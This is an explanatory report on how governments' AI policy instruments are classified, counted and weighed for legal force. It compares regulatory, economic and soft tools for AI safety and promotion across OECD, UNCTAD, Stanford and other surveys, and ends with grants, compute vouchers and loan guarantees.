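# The policy instruments governments use for AI safety and for AI promotion

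## How policy instruments are classified

Governments act on artificial intelligence (AI) with the tools they already use for energy, medicine and farming. They pass laws, pay grants, give tax breaks, buy goods and services, publish advice and set up public bodies. Scholars of public policy call each of these a policy instrument, a tool for changing what people or firms do. The conventional definition comes from Evert Vedung. In *The Choice of Innovation Policy Instruments*, Borrás and Edquist (2013) take from it that an instrument has a purpose and needs political support as well as an effect.

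AI policy has two broad aims. A safety measure's stated aim is to reduce harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, misuse, discrimination or loss of human control. A promotion measure's stated aim is to increase AI research, investment, infrastructure or use. A common claim is that governments use voluntary guidance for safety, and money, contracts and tax relief for promotion. Testing this claim requires classifying the tools in a way that does not assume it is true.

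A policy's aim and the tool used to pursue it can vary independently. In the 1990s Ireland, Israel and Taiwan all tried to build an information-technology industry. Ireland courted foreign investors, Israel gave grants for research projects that private firms had devised, and Taiwan had public research agencies lead the work. Borrás and Edquist, who take the case from the political scientist Dan Breznitz, judge all three rather successful.

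### Resources, coercion and the three classes

There is no agreed list of policy instruments. A comparative table in the Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* includes one inventory with 62 economic tools, another with seven classes and 24 subdivisions, and several others that divide the field differently. The main typologies differ in the question each one starts from.

In 1983, the political scientist Christopher Hood classified policy instruments by the government resources they draw on. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, lists four resources, using Hood's terms. Nodality is the government's place at the centre of information networks. Authority is its legal power to command or forbid. Treasure is money, or anything else it can exchange. Organisation is its people, skills, land and the like. *Deciding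 how to respond* (2025), a proposed framework for policymakers facing new AI systems, gives AI examples for each. A best-practice guide draws on nodality, a statute against harmful uses on authority, seed funding on treasure, and a permanent inspectorate on organisation.

Hood also separated tools that collect information about society ("detectors") from tools that act on it ("effectors"), which makes eight categories in all. This distinction is useful for AI. For example, a portal where developers must report accidents is a detector and a ban is an effector, though both rest on legal authority. Revisiting the scheme two decades later, Hood argued that changes in technology make it even more necessary to compare tools in terms that do not depend on any technology. This suggests that the scheme is still useful despite its age.

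Vedung's typology classifies policy instruments by how much coercion the government uses. Regulation is the stick, such as a fine for an AI developer that conceals a serious accident; economic means are the carrot, such as a tax credit for firms that adopt AI; and information is the sermon, such as a public campaign about responsible use. Coercion also varies within each class. Capano and Engeli (2022) explain in *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research* that Vedung ranks a prohibition as more coercive than a licence, and funding that depends on performance as more coercive than a plain subsidy.

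Olejniczak et al. (2025) looked at 20 leading articles that cite *Carrots, Sticks and Sermons*, the 1998 book in which Vedung set out the triad, and found that only 7 applied the typology directly. They also want to add a class for behavioural tools such as nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented.

Borrás and Edquist take over the same three-way split for innovation policy and give it the names that suit AI policy best:

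- **Regulatory instruments** are legal rules that oblige people to act within set limits. Sanctions usually back them, such as fines or the temporary withdrawal of a right. A law that requires AI developers to publish information about their models belongs here.
- **Economic instruments** give or take resources, in cash or in kind. A research grant is cash; free time on a public supercomputer is the same thing in kind. A levy that discourages an activity counts too.
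- **Soft instruments** are voluntary and work by persuasion, advice and agreement. A code of conduct for AI developers is a typical case.

Their third class is wider than Vedung's sermon because it includes voluntary agreements, partnerships between government and business, and non-binding technical standards. This matters for AI, where companies and governments have often settled on promises instead of rules. Capano and Engeli note that Hood's scheme has little room for instruments that firms or professions design for themselves, such as voluntary targets for greenhouse gas emissions. A safety pledge by AI companies would be just as hard to place in it.

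The three classes have no obvious place for public bodies such as AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and research their risks. These bodies fit under Hood's "organisation", but within the three classes they can be classified by what they do. Testing models by agreement with their developers is a soft instrument, while a legal power to demand access is a regulatory one.

Capano and Engeli compare five of the most cited typologies and find that the same tool can fall into different classes. Vedung classes a sanction as regulation because it coerces, while Schneider and Ingram, who sort tools by the behaviour they rely on, class it as an incentive because people comply to avoid it. Funding schemes are almost impossible to classify without knowing the details of each. Capano and Engeli rate Vedung's three-class typology as the most economical of the five but low on reliability,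 so two teams coding different countries could easily classify the same tool differently. They recommend choosing an existing typology with its weaknesses in mind, since a new one would have flaws too. For AI measures, it is therefore sensible to record more than the class.

### Supply and demand

Instruments in all these classes can also be divided into supply-side and demand-side. Supply-side instruments help people create new things, and include research grants, tax credits for research and development (R&D), and support for training. Demand-side instruments create a market for new things or shape what buyers ask for. The main one is public procurement, which is government purchasing from outside suppliers, but standards and some regulations also act on demand. For example, a grant to a university AI laboratory acts on supply, while a health ministry's order for a diagnostic system that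 nobody has built yet acts on demand. Borrás and Edquist call this kind of order public procurement for innovation.

The textbook case for intervention favours the supply side. Edler and Fagerberg (2017), in *Innovation policy*, trace it to economists working mainly at the RAND Corporation, a research arm of the US military establishment, after the Second World War. These economists argued that new knowledge is a public good, because anyone can use it without paying. A firm that funds research therefore captures only part of the benefit, and firms as a group do less research than would be best for society. On this view, the government can close the gap by paying for public research, subsidising private R&D or strengthening intellectual property rights, all of which governments were doing long before the theory was developed.

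Edler and Fagerberg also describe criticisms of this approach. Nobody can say what the right level of R&D is for a given country or industry, and a government that guesses badly may make things worse. Surveys show that firms in most industries worry little about being unable to keep the gains from their innovations. Much of the value also comes from improvements that users and suppliers make after a product's launch, which a policy aimed only at invention will miss.

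Borrás and Edquist argued in 2013 that science and technology policy relied too heavily on supply-side instruments. The OECD (2012) treated supply-side and demand-side instruments as complements that a government has to balance. A government that buys AI systems promotes them from the demand side, and as a customer it can also specify what it wants, including safety.

### The OECD.AI scheme

The best-known classification made specifically for AI is the OECD's. Since 2019 the organisation has collected AI policies from governments through an online survey, which officials known as national contact points fill in. Guidance that the OECD updated in February 2023 gives those officials 25 policy instruments to choose from, in four clusters:

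- governance
- financial support
- AI enablers and other incentives
- guidance and regulation

The 25 instruments include "National strategies, agendas and plans" and "Emerging AI-related regulation". Each initiative should have at least one instrument and may have several. Officials who cannot find an exact match pick the nearest one.

This classification works well enough for finding policies, but it is flawed as a way to test the claim about safety and promotion. Its fourth cluster combines guidance and regulation, so an advice leaflet and a law with fines are grouped together, even though half of the claim is about the difference between them. Government officials also choose the labels themselves, each deciding what counts as the nearest match.

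In July 2025 the OECD launched a redesigned database, the Global AI Initiatives Navigator (Price, 2025, *Introducing GAIIN*). It replaces the earlier database, covers more jurisdictions and fixes part of the problem. The navigator's entry for itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (OECD, 2025), has fields for category, type of initiative, status, starting year and whether the initiative is binding, which this one is not. A choice between binding and non-binding still leaves no obvious place for a duty that applies only to companies that take a government contract.

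Alongside strategies and rules, the OECD's navigator also lists software that governments run for their own purposes, such as a Turkish system that scores open-ended exam answers, a tool that summarises replies to public consultations, and another that writes up meetings. These are uses of AI by the state, but they are not instruments in the sense above, because they are not meant to change what people or firms do with AI.

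### Three labels for each measure

Testing the claim takes three labels for every measure. The aim is safety, promotion or both. The class is regulatory, economic or soft, as in Borrás and Edquist. The force is one of the following:

- *Generally binding*: compulsory for everyone within a law's scope, whether or not they deal with the government.
- *Conditionally binding*: compulsory only for those who accept a public contract, grant, loan or other benefit.
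- *Voluntary*: no legal penalty for non-compliance.

Five common kinds of measure come out like this:

| Measure | Aim | Class | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for AI research and development | Promotion | Economic | Conditionally binding |
| Tax exemption for data centres | Promotion | Economic | Conditionally binding |
| Risk-management guideline | Safety | Soft | Voluntary |
| Transparency law for AI developers | Safety | Regulatory | Generally binding |
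| Safety clause in a government contract | Safety | Economic | Conditionally binding |

Companies choose whether to apply for an R&D grant, but one that takes the money must do the research and account for the spending. If it does not, the government may recover the money, which is known as clawback. A grant's aim depends on the research it funds, so a grant for making AI systems less dangerous is a safety measure with the same class and force as other R&D grants. Classifying a grant as conditionally binding means only that the recipient has some duty, which may have nothing to do with safety.

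The tax exemption is classified here as a financial instrument, although a legislature has to write it into a statute. The tie-breaker is what moves the company, and a data-centre operator responds to the money. Capano and Engeli report that earlier critics of Hood raised the same problem, pointing out that any tax programme uses both legal authority and treasure. The exemption is conditionally binding if the statute attaches terms, such as a minimum investment, and voluntary if it attaches none, because it then imposes no duty.

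The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a clear example of a guideline. It organises the handling of AI risks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records it as voluntary, with no approval requirement of its own. Its status can change, even if its text does not, when a law or contract incorporates it. The framework is then still classified as a guideline, and the law or contract is classified separately.

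A transparency law counts as generally binding even if it covers only a handful of very large developers, because a developer within its scope cannot avoid it by declining to do business with the government.

The contract clause shows why an instrument's class and its force need separate labels. Borrás and Edquist count contractual agreements as soft instruments, along with codes of conduct. *Deciding how to respond* lists rules on AI procurement under both authority and treasure and marks them as hybrids. Neither placement quite fits a clause that requires a supplier to report security failures in a chatbot it has sold to a ministry. The duty is not general, because the supplier could have refused the contract, but it is hardly voluntary once the supplier has signed, because failing to report would be a breach. The clause is an economic instrument because the government's leverage is its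 money. A rule ordering ministries to put the clause in their contracts would be a separate measure, binding on officials.

*Deciding how to respond* classifies grants tied to compliance as "compulsory", the same level of intervention as binding legislation. That label seems too strong, because a rich company can turn down a grant, and how much a grant can compel depends on how much the company wants it.

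### Where the labels strain

Capano and Engeli point to a weakness in classifying measures by their stated aim, which is that governments choose their words for political reasons. They cite the American scholar Lester Salamon's example of Franklin Roosevelt, who added a limited employee contribution to Social Security so that the programme would pass as insurance. Classifying by effects is worse, because almost every measure would end up under "both". Borrás and Edquist describe how a ban on a polluting chemical forces firms to invent substitutes, and a strict AI safety law might raise investment in much the same way. The "both" label belongs to measures whose own text gives both safety and promotion as reasons. For example, Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, listed in the navigator, has pillars for protecting Canadians and for speeding up adoption. Even then, it is better to label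 the grants, rules and guidelines in such a strategy separately.

"Safety" itself causes more serious trouble. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and measured which words keep company with "safety". They moved a window of 15 words along each text and scored every pair of words by normalised pointwise mutual information. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows containing each word and p(x,y) is the share containing both, the score is

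ln[ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] ÷ ( −ln p(x,y) ).

A score of 0 means that the words meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they only ever appear together.

In the EU texts, the word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" (0.517), which fits a tradition of product law concerned with injury. In the US texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342), both engineering terms. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the word most closely associated with it was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China are governing different things under one name, and that this leads them to choose different tools.

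The European result looks well supported, with 715 windows containing both words. The American result has much weaker support than the scores suggest. "Robustness" occurs in only 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety". Because a single mention of a word can appear in up to 15 overlapping windows, the finding may rest on one sentence. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts can differ from what officials do.

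Some instruments are still hard to code. A Chinese rule that requires AI services to filter out content the state regards as destabilising has a stated aim of preventing harm, so it is a safety measure by the definition above, though few Western safety researchers would call it one. Excluding it would mean replacing the government's stated aim with an outsider's view of what harm is. It is better to include it and separately track the narrower category of frontier safety, which covers severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier safety barely appears in the vocabulary Guo and Zhang mapped, where loss of control is not among the twenty terms most closely associated with "safety" in any of the three sets of texts. The force label is less affected by this problem, since a duty to test a model before release is either binding or not, whatever harm it addresses.

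Regulatory sandboxes let a company test a product under a regulator's supervision while some of the usual rules are relaxed. The company gets to market sooner, and the regulator sees problems early. The OECD's *Steering AI's Future* groups sandboxes with standards under "agile governance", a category that doesn't specify whether the aim is safety or promotion. A sandbox whose founding rules include both purposes is classified as "both" by aim and as regulatory by type. It is also conditionally binding, because companies can choose whether to enter but must accept the supervisor's terms if they do.

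Export controls on advanced AI chips are regulatory and generally binding, but they fit neither the safety nor the promotion category well. They resemble safety measures because they restrict AI, but they mainly aim to deny rivals a military or strategic advantage, and the same chips are no safer when used at home. Counting these controls as safety measures would make safety policy look more binding than it is, because they include some of the strictest rules in AI policy. They should count as safety measures only where the text of the rule names a harm from AI systems themselves, such as their use in building weapons, and should otherwise be classified separately as security measures.

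## What surveys of AI policies count

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counts AI policies by type of instrument, drawing on the OECD's database. More than a third of the instruments are national strategies, AI-related regulations or public consultations. The shares below are percentages of all the instruments in each group of countries.

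| Instrument | Developed | Developing |
|---|---|---|
| National strategies, agendas and plans | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| Emerging AI-related regulation | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Public consultations | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Networking and collaborative platforms | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Project grants for public research | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Grants for business R&D and innovation | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| AI computing and research infrastructure | 4.6 | 3.0 |
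| Data access and sharing | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI use in the public sector | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| Regulatory oversight and ethical advice bodies | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| AI co-ordination or monitoring bodies | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| AI skills and education | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Public awareness campaigns | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Fellowships, postgraduate loans and scholarships | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge transfers and business advice | 2.5 | 1.9 |

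Rarer instruments make up the remaining 12% in developed countries and 14% in developing ones.

These figures only weakly support the claim that governments use voluntary guidance for safety and money for promotion. In developed countries, regulation (11.6%) is slightly more common than the two kinds of research grant combined (10.8%). Adding fellowships and computing infrastructure raises the promotion total to 17.9%, a modest lead over regulation. The labels are also too broad to settle the question, because "emerging AI-related regulation" could include both a law that enables self-driving cars and a ban on social scoring.

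The figures differ most clearly between developed and developing countries. Research grants have a larger share in developed countries (10.8%) than in developing ones (4.8%), which UNCTAD links to developed countries' larger R&D budgets. Developing countries more often list the use of AI in their own administrations. The figures for developing countries warrant caution because the OECD data cover only a few of them.

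UNCTAD's case studies come closer to supporting the claim than its figures do. They describe China, the EU and the US as cautious about regulating AI development while investing heavily in the supply chain, from semiconductors to data centres. A count of instruments doesn't measure the size of that investment. For example, the US CHIPS and Science Act is a single statute, but UNCTAD puts it at $250 billion.

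### What governments planned

Strategies are the largest group in UNCTAD's table, and one strategy can contain more than a hundred measures. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) hand-coded 1,829 measures proposed in the AI strategies of 22 countries and the EU. They classified each measure by type of instrument, using nine types grouped under Hood's four resources, and recorded whether it referred to the responsible development of AI.

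Half of the instruments they found, 941 of 1,875, were financial. There are more instruments than measures because one measure can combine several. The paper's average of 83.7 instruments per strategy implies a total of about 1,925, but the difference is too small to change the proportions much. Of the 941 financial instruments, 816 were direct public investment and 125 were incentives such as tax breaks and training vouchers. Laws and other hard rules numbered 158, about a sixth as many as the financial instruments.

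That supports the part of the claim about promotion. The part about safety has less support, since governments proposed hard rules (158) about as often as guidelines and frameworks (146). France and the Czech Republic leaned towards direct regulation, while Norway, Denmark and the United States leaned towards non-binding documents. But many of the hard rules had little to do with safety. They included immigration laws to attract skilled workers, which are promotion measures, as well as rules on cybersecurity and data protection.

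The second code, responsibility, comes closer to safety. It applied to 400 of the 1,829 measures (21.9%). Of these, 311 were coded as active, meaning the government attached specific steps, while the other 89 only flagged an issue for later. The 400 overstates the amount of safety policy because it includes 130 measures that use AI to achieve social goals, such as a Chinese plan for early warnings about energy use and pollution. A narrower group, measures that safeguard rights and interests, made up 12.7% of the total, or roughly 230. This is probably the best available estimate of how much of these strategies was about safety in a broad sense.

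Djeffal and colleagues also asked whether a government's general style predicted its interest in responsibility. They sorted the strategies into four ideal types and found that the "entrepreneurial" type, which invests heavily, often coincided with the "regulatory" type, which relies on laws and oversight bodies, doing so in ten cases. Strategies of both types tended to contain more responsibility measures, but most of the correlation disappeared when the researchers used shares instead of absolute numbers. This is probably because longer strategies contain more measures of every kind. China's has 219 instruments, while Austria's has 10. Djeffal and colleagues conclude that responsibility spans all four types, which is evidence against a simple division between countries that spend on AI and countries that protect against its risks.

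The coding looks careful, and the codebook and raw data are public. Oddly, the paper illustrates safeguarding with a quotation from the British strategy, although the United Kingdom is not among the 23 rows of its results. More seriously, strategies list intentions, many of which never become policy, and these documents are old. The ones the paper quotes date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act of 2024. South Korea, whose strategy was coded, has since passed a framework law on AI. A similar survey today would presumably find more binding rules on safety and far more spending on computing power.

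In a more recent preprint covering many of the same countries, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) found that funding and the creation of new institutions are the most common instruments. This agrees with the earlier study on funding, but the two teams defined their categories differently, which makes a closer comparison difficult. Azin and Zandhessami use ten types and separate tax incentives, skills programmes and demonstration projects from research funding, while the earlier team counted tax breaks, training vouchers and many kinds of government-funded programmes as finance.

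The preprint is also weaker evidence than the earlier study. Its authors describe their sample as "15-20" strategies, even in the methods section, where readers would expect an exact number. Their table lists twenty, none of them published after 2021, although the text gives a range of 2017 to 2025. They do report a reasonable check on their coding. Two researchers coded each document, and their agreement on which components it contained reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa is

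(pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A good kappa shows that two people applied the same categories in the same way, but it cannot make up for an unclear sample.

### How much of it binds

These counts are weakest on legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) addresses it directly. The study covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in nineteen countries and the EU. It excludes the United States and China because it concerns places that host no frontier developer. The team extracted individual provisions, rather than counting whole documents, in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating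 models, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found no provision, they recorded the absence as a finding.

Of the 101 relevant instruments found, 20 were binding law, and these contained 22% of the provisions. About four-fifths of this safety policy therefore consists of guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed, which strongly supports the idea that safety policy is mostly non-binding.

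Governments are fairly willing to ban particular uses of AI, but they seldom compel the companies that build models to test them or to disclose what went wrong. Of the 90 provisions that forbid a particular use, about half are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the 24 that forbid a capability. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI, only 6 are in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Of the 27 provisions on incident reporting, 19 attach no consequence to a failure to report.

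Several features of the study affect how far the 22% can travel:

- The researchers left out voluntary commitments by industry, which would have lowered the binding share.
- They also left out AI-wide and technology-neutral laws that do not address risks specific to general-purpose models, as well as everything to do with defence. Many of those laws bind, so including them might have raised it.
- They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, partly for the languages the team could read, and warn against generalising from them.
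- They made one record per section of a document, so a law drafted in many short sections counts for more than one drafted in a few long ones.

According to the abstract, there is also no jurisdiction outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the body of the paper cites one in Article 30 of South Korea's framework law. The data cut-off was 30 July 2026, and local experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. Translation was a weak point because the team relied partly on AI for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

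Legal form is also an imperfect guide to what companies feel obliged to do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, counting binding provisions will understate how obliged firms feel in Japan, where Schwab and colleagues found coverage of all four areas but no hard law.

Oxera (2026), a consultancy, sorted AI policies in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) into four groups by legal character. The largest group was guidance on how to implement existing rules, and few individual countries had passed AI laws of their own. This is weaker evidence that safety policy is soft than it first appears, because such guidance often exists only because there is a binding law to implement. In the EU that law is the AI Act, which applies in every member state without national legislation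 to copy it. Oxera mostly relied on the OECD's labels and added some policies by its own judgement, including two for the UK. It left out grants and other spending, so its results can't be used to compare safety policy with promotion.

### Laws that promote

A count of AI laws is an unreliable measure of hard safety policy because many AI laws have other purposes. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that the United States passed 25 AI-related bills at federal level between 2016 and 2025. South Korea passed 17, and Japan and France passed 10 each. One of the laws it highlights is Japan's act to promote AI research and use, which sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how well countries manage AI risk, handles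 such laws better because it has a separate indicator for AI laws that impose obligations. A promotion act that imposes none falls under a different indicator, together with bills still before a legislature.

A rising count of American AI regulations does not necessarily mean more control of AI. Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. Of the seven 2025 measures it describes in detail, five are executive orders to speed up data centre construction, promote exports of American AI, teach AI in schools, remove federal rules or discourage state ones. The other two restrict trade in chips, model weights and personal data on security grounds, and the administration has rescinded one of them. None of the seven mainly targets harm from AI systems. Many promotion measures, then, take legal form and involve little or no grant spending.

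Counting only legislation can understate how much a country regulates AI. Stanford HAI credits China with one AI law, the same number as Argentina. That count apparently excludes China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which place obligations on providers but were issued by the Cyberspace Administration.

### Why the totals disagree

Stanford counts 25 American AI laws, while *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 14. The paper's figure comes from a search of 82,967 bills from six Congresses, beginning in 2015. The search found 558 bills with AI in their titles, of which 14 had become law. Searching titles misses AI provisions in broader laws, which probably explains most of the difference. Stanford counts an omnibus law once, however many AI provisions it contains.

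The scan also shows that including proposals can greatly inflate a count, since only about one AI bill in forty became law. The same paper describes a collection of AI policy instruments from many jurisdictions. Of the 1,233 audited, 428 were in force and 792 were still pending. Counting all of them as policy would give nearly three times the number in force. This matters for testing the claim because proposed safety laws are often much stricter than enacted ones. In Schwab and colleagues' data, all the mandatory risk-assessment language outside the EU and South Korea comes from bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

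The OECD's database, on which UNCTAD and Oxera both rely, has grown through both new policies and wider coverage. An older OECD page, *National AI policies & strategies*, gave a total of over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories, plus the EU. According to the OECD, the redesigned navigator launched with more than 1,300 from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. The OECD's announcement has no breakdown by instrument, so UNCTAD's table remains the closest thing to one.

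Old programmes also add to the total. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a count by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, found entries that began long before modern AI policy. Italy had listed a supercomputing centre with a start date of 1969, the year the research consortium behind it was founded. Belgium had listed a research programme from 1986, and Australia a scheme from 1991 that supports joint projects between researchers and industry. These are mostly general funding schemes that governments relabelled or simply included. They inflate the count of promotion policies, because research funding has existed for much longer than rules on AI safety.

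Because governments submit many of the entries themselves, the totals also depend on what each ministry regards as AI policy. OECD analysts can update entries, which should correct factual errors but is less likely to correct an overly broad definition of AI policy. Ministries have a clear motive to list their funding programmes but little motive to list rules that industry dislikes. The OECD and the European Commission collect data on science policy in a similar way, with experts in each country choosing codes from a fixed list. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) describes a pilot in six countries that compares the experts' answers with ones a language model produced from the same kind of documents. Such comparisons could show how much the answers depend on who fills in the form.

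Every entry also counts once, whatever its reach. The OECD's navigator lists Canada's national strategy alongside a municipal ordinance from Escobar and a programme that helped 115 companies in the Argentine province of Córdoba develop their first uses of AI. Entries count whether or not they achieved their aims, and UNCTAD reports that only about 10% of the AI policies in the OECD's data have been evaluated.

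### Matching aims with instruments

A proper test of the claim needs a table of objectives against instruments. Azin and Zandhessami come nearest to producing one. They scored each strategy from 0 to 3 on every pairing of an objective with an instrument. A score of 1 meant only that both appeared in the same document, and a 3 meant that the text explicitly connected them and explained how. Economic competitiveness was linked most strongly to funding and the creation of new institutions. Ethical objectives were often poorly matched with regulation.

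This is the pattern the claim predicts, and it is the most direct evidence for the claim in any of these surveys, but it is thin. The scores measure how closely two ideas are linked in a text, so a government that promises €1 million for AI start-ups and explains the promise well would outscore one that spends €1 billion without explanation. The sample problems described above also apply.

*Mapping and Comparing AI Policy Portfolios*, a paper by García-García and Fernández i Marín for a conference of the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR), uses language models to classify each AI policy by its target and its instrument across a diverse set of countries. The method is designed to work for regions, cities and other areas of policy as well. The abstract describes the approach but gives no counts. If the "targets" separate safety from promotion, the dataset, once finished, could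 show which instruments governments use for each.

Other recent projects classify the content of policies in finer detail but don't record which instrument each policy uses. The largest archive of this kind is AGORA, maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), it holds most federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed in the US since 2020, along with most executive orders on AI. Researchers at MIT scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on how well they covered each of 24 types of AI risk. A rating of good coverage required specific references and several sentences of description, so a voluntary standard can score as highly as a statute with fines.

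AGORA also excludes most general laws that apply to AI, such as those on consumer protection. This makes safety policy look less binding than it is, because companies that sell AI have to obey those laws. The exclusion also leaves out some promotion policy, such as general research tax credits that benefit AI companies without mentioning them.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool that scores a policy text on ten attributes, including safety and security, industrial policy, and national security. Because the tool scores each attribute separately, a law can count as both a safety measure and a promotion measure. A single label would misdescribe South Korea's framework act, for example, which supports the AI industry and also places duties on it.

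### The United Kingdom counted three ways

The UK appears in several of these datasets, and it looks like a different country in each.

| Measure | Result for the UK | Resulting profile |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 44 provisions on risks from general-purpose AI; ten items of guidance on implementing law; six AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025 | Busy on safety, mostly through guidance |
| Money | $1.6 billion in public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 | Europe's biggest public buyer of AI |
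| Legal force | No binding duty on model developers to assess risks, test models or report incidents | Almost no hard safety policy for developers |

Schwab and colleagues counted 44 provisions in the UK, 45 in Australia and 20 in India. By this measure the UK is among the most active governments in their sample. Oxera counted ten items of guidance for the UK, close to the twelve it counted for the EU institutions. The figure of six laws comes from Stanford's count.

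The money figure gives almost no information about safety. Stanford HAI drew it from records of government contracts. The UK accounts for more than two-fifths of the $3.7 billion it found across Europe, and the British total for 2024 alone was $454 million. Writing guidance costs little, and most of that cost is staff time, which never appears in a register of contracts. The records also don't separate contracts by purpose, so one for checking an AI system's safety would count the same as one for a chatbot. Some amounts are upper limits on long-term purchasing agreements, which departments may never spend in full.

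Stanford's European data also leave out grants, so they can't be compared directly with the $20.4 billion it found for the United States, which includes $15.9 billion in grants. American contracts and similar agreements alone total about $4.6 billion, nearly three times the British figure. The spending records show that the British government puts substantial money into the AI market, but they cannot show whether it does so to promote the industry or because it needs the software.

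Taking legal force into account changes the results most. The UK has ten provisions on systemic risk that assign the task to public authorities, more than any other country in the study, but none is in binding law. Its AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. The data also include seven British prohibitions, which are worded as obligations, and at most one falls outside manipulation, children's safety and human rights.

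## Grants, computing power, loans and equity stakes

Budgets are a better guide to a government's aims than contract records because they usually name the programme being funded. They are still hard to compare, because a government does not get back a billion pounds it pays in grants, while loan guarantees for the same amount may never cost it anything and shares might return a profit. Announcements often add these together, along with private money that the government hopes to attract.

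### Who bears the risk

| Tool | What the government provides | If the project fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive grant | Money that the winner need not repay | The government loses the grant | The recipient keeps the profit |
| State-owned computing centre | Free or cheap computing time | The government has an idle or outdated machine | Users keep what they make |
| Computing voucher | Part of a firm's computing bill | The government loses what it has paid so far | The firm keeps the profit |
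| Advance purchase | A promise to buy computing time later | The private owner loses its investment | The owner keeps the profit |
| Loan or guarantee | Credit, or a promise to repay the lender | The government loses the unpaid part | The government recovers the money, with interest or a fee |
| Equity stake | Money in exchange for shares | The shares lose their value | The government shares the gain |

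A competitive grant begins with a call for proposals. Applicants describe a project, reviewers rank the proposals, and the funder pays the winners, often in instalments as they report progress. Many funders ask companies to contribute some of their own money, which leaves them with part of the risk.

One reason for public funding is that a firm captures only part of the value of its research. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, describes a second. Investors cannot judge an early idea unless the inventor reveals it, but others may then take it. A young company that has only an idea also lacks collateral for a loan. Grants can fill this funding gap. They can also steer money towards riskier work than tax credits do, since firms tend to claim credits for incremental research they would have done anyway. However, taxpayers then depend on officials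 to choose projects well.

Governments provide computing power as a grant in kind in several ways. The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers apply to use. The state pays for the hardware and bears the risk that it will quickly become outdated. Governments can also issue vouchers, which let a firm choose its supplier while the state pays part of the bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in July 2025, and India's national AI programme pays up to 40% of the computing costs of eligible users. A government can stop issuing vouchers at any time, so its long-term risk is small, but much of the money ends up with the companies that own the chips.

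The European Union plans to support its planned AI gigafactories, large data centres for training advanced models, by buying computing time in advance. Its supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and member states will buy the time from the winning consortia. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public side as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose orders make it easier to raise private capital. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece by a think tank, explains the terms. EU law also allowed a direct contribution to construction costs, but the tender offers only guaranteed purchases. The EU's share is capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. If they match it exactly, public buyers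 will cover about a third of that cost. They will pay only once the machines are running, so the private partners have to finance the site first.

That protects taxpayers from paying for a centre that is never built, but they could still pay for capacity that nobody needs, because the purchase is guaranteed whatever the demand. The owners also need other customers, and the tender allows these to be global cloud companies. Open Future objects that a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on those companies may need them as its biggest clients.

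Loans and guarantees produce the largest gap between the announced sum and the likely cost. If a government guarantees a loan of size G, the borrower defaults with probability p, and the lender recovers a share r of the debt, the expected cost is

p × (1 − r) × G.

If a government guarantees a $1 billion loan with a 10% chance of default and 40% recovery, its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.6 × $1 billion, or $60 million, though the announced figure will still be $1 billion. This calculation treats each loan separately, but AI borrowers depend on the same customers and the same chips. A slump in demand for computing could make many of them default at once, so a government that guarantees loans across the whole sector bears more risk than the expected cost suggests.

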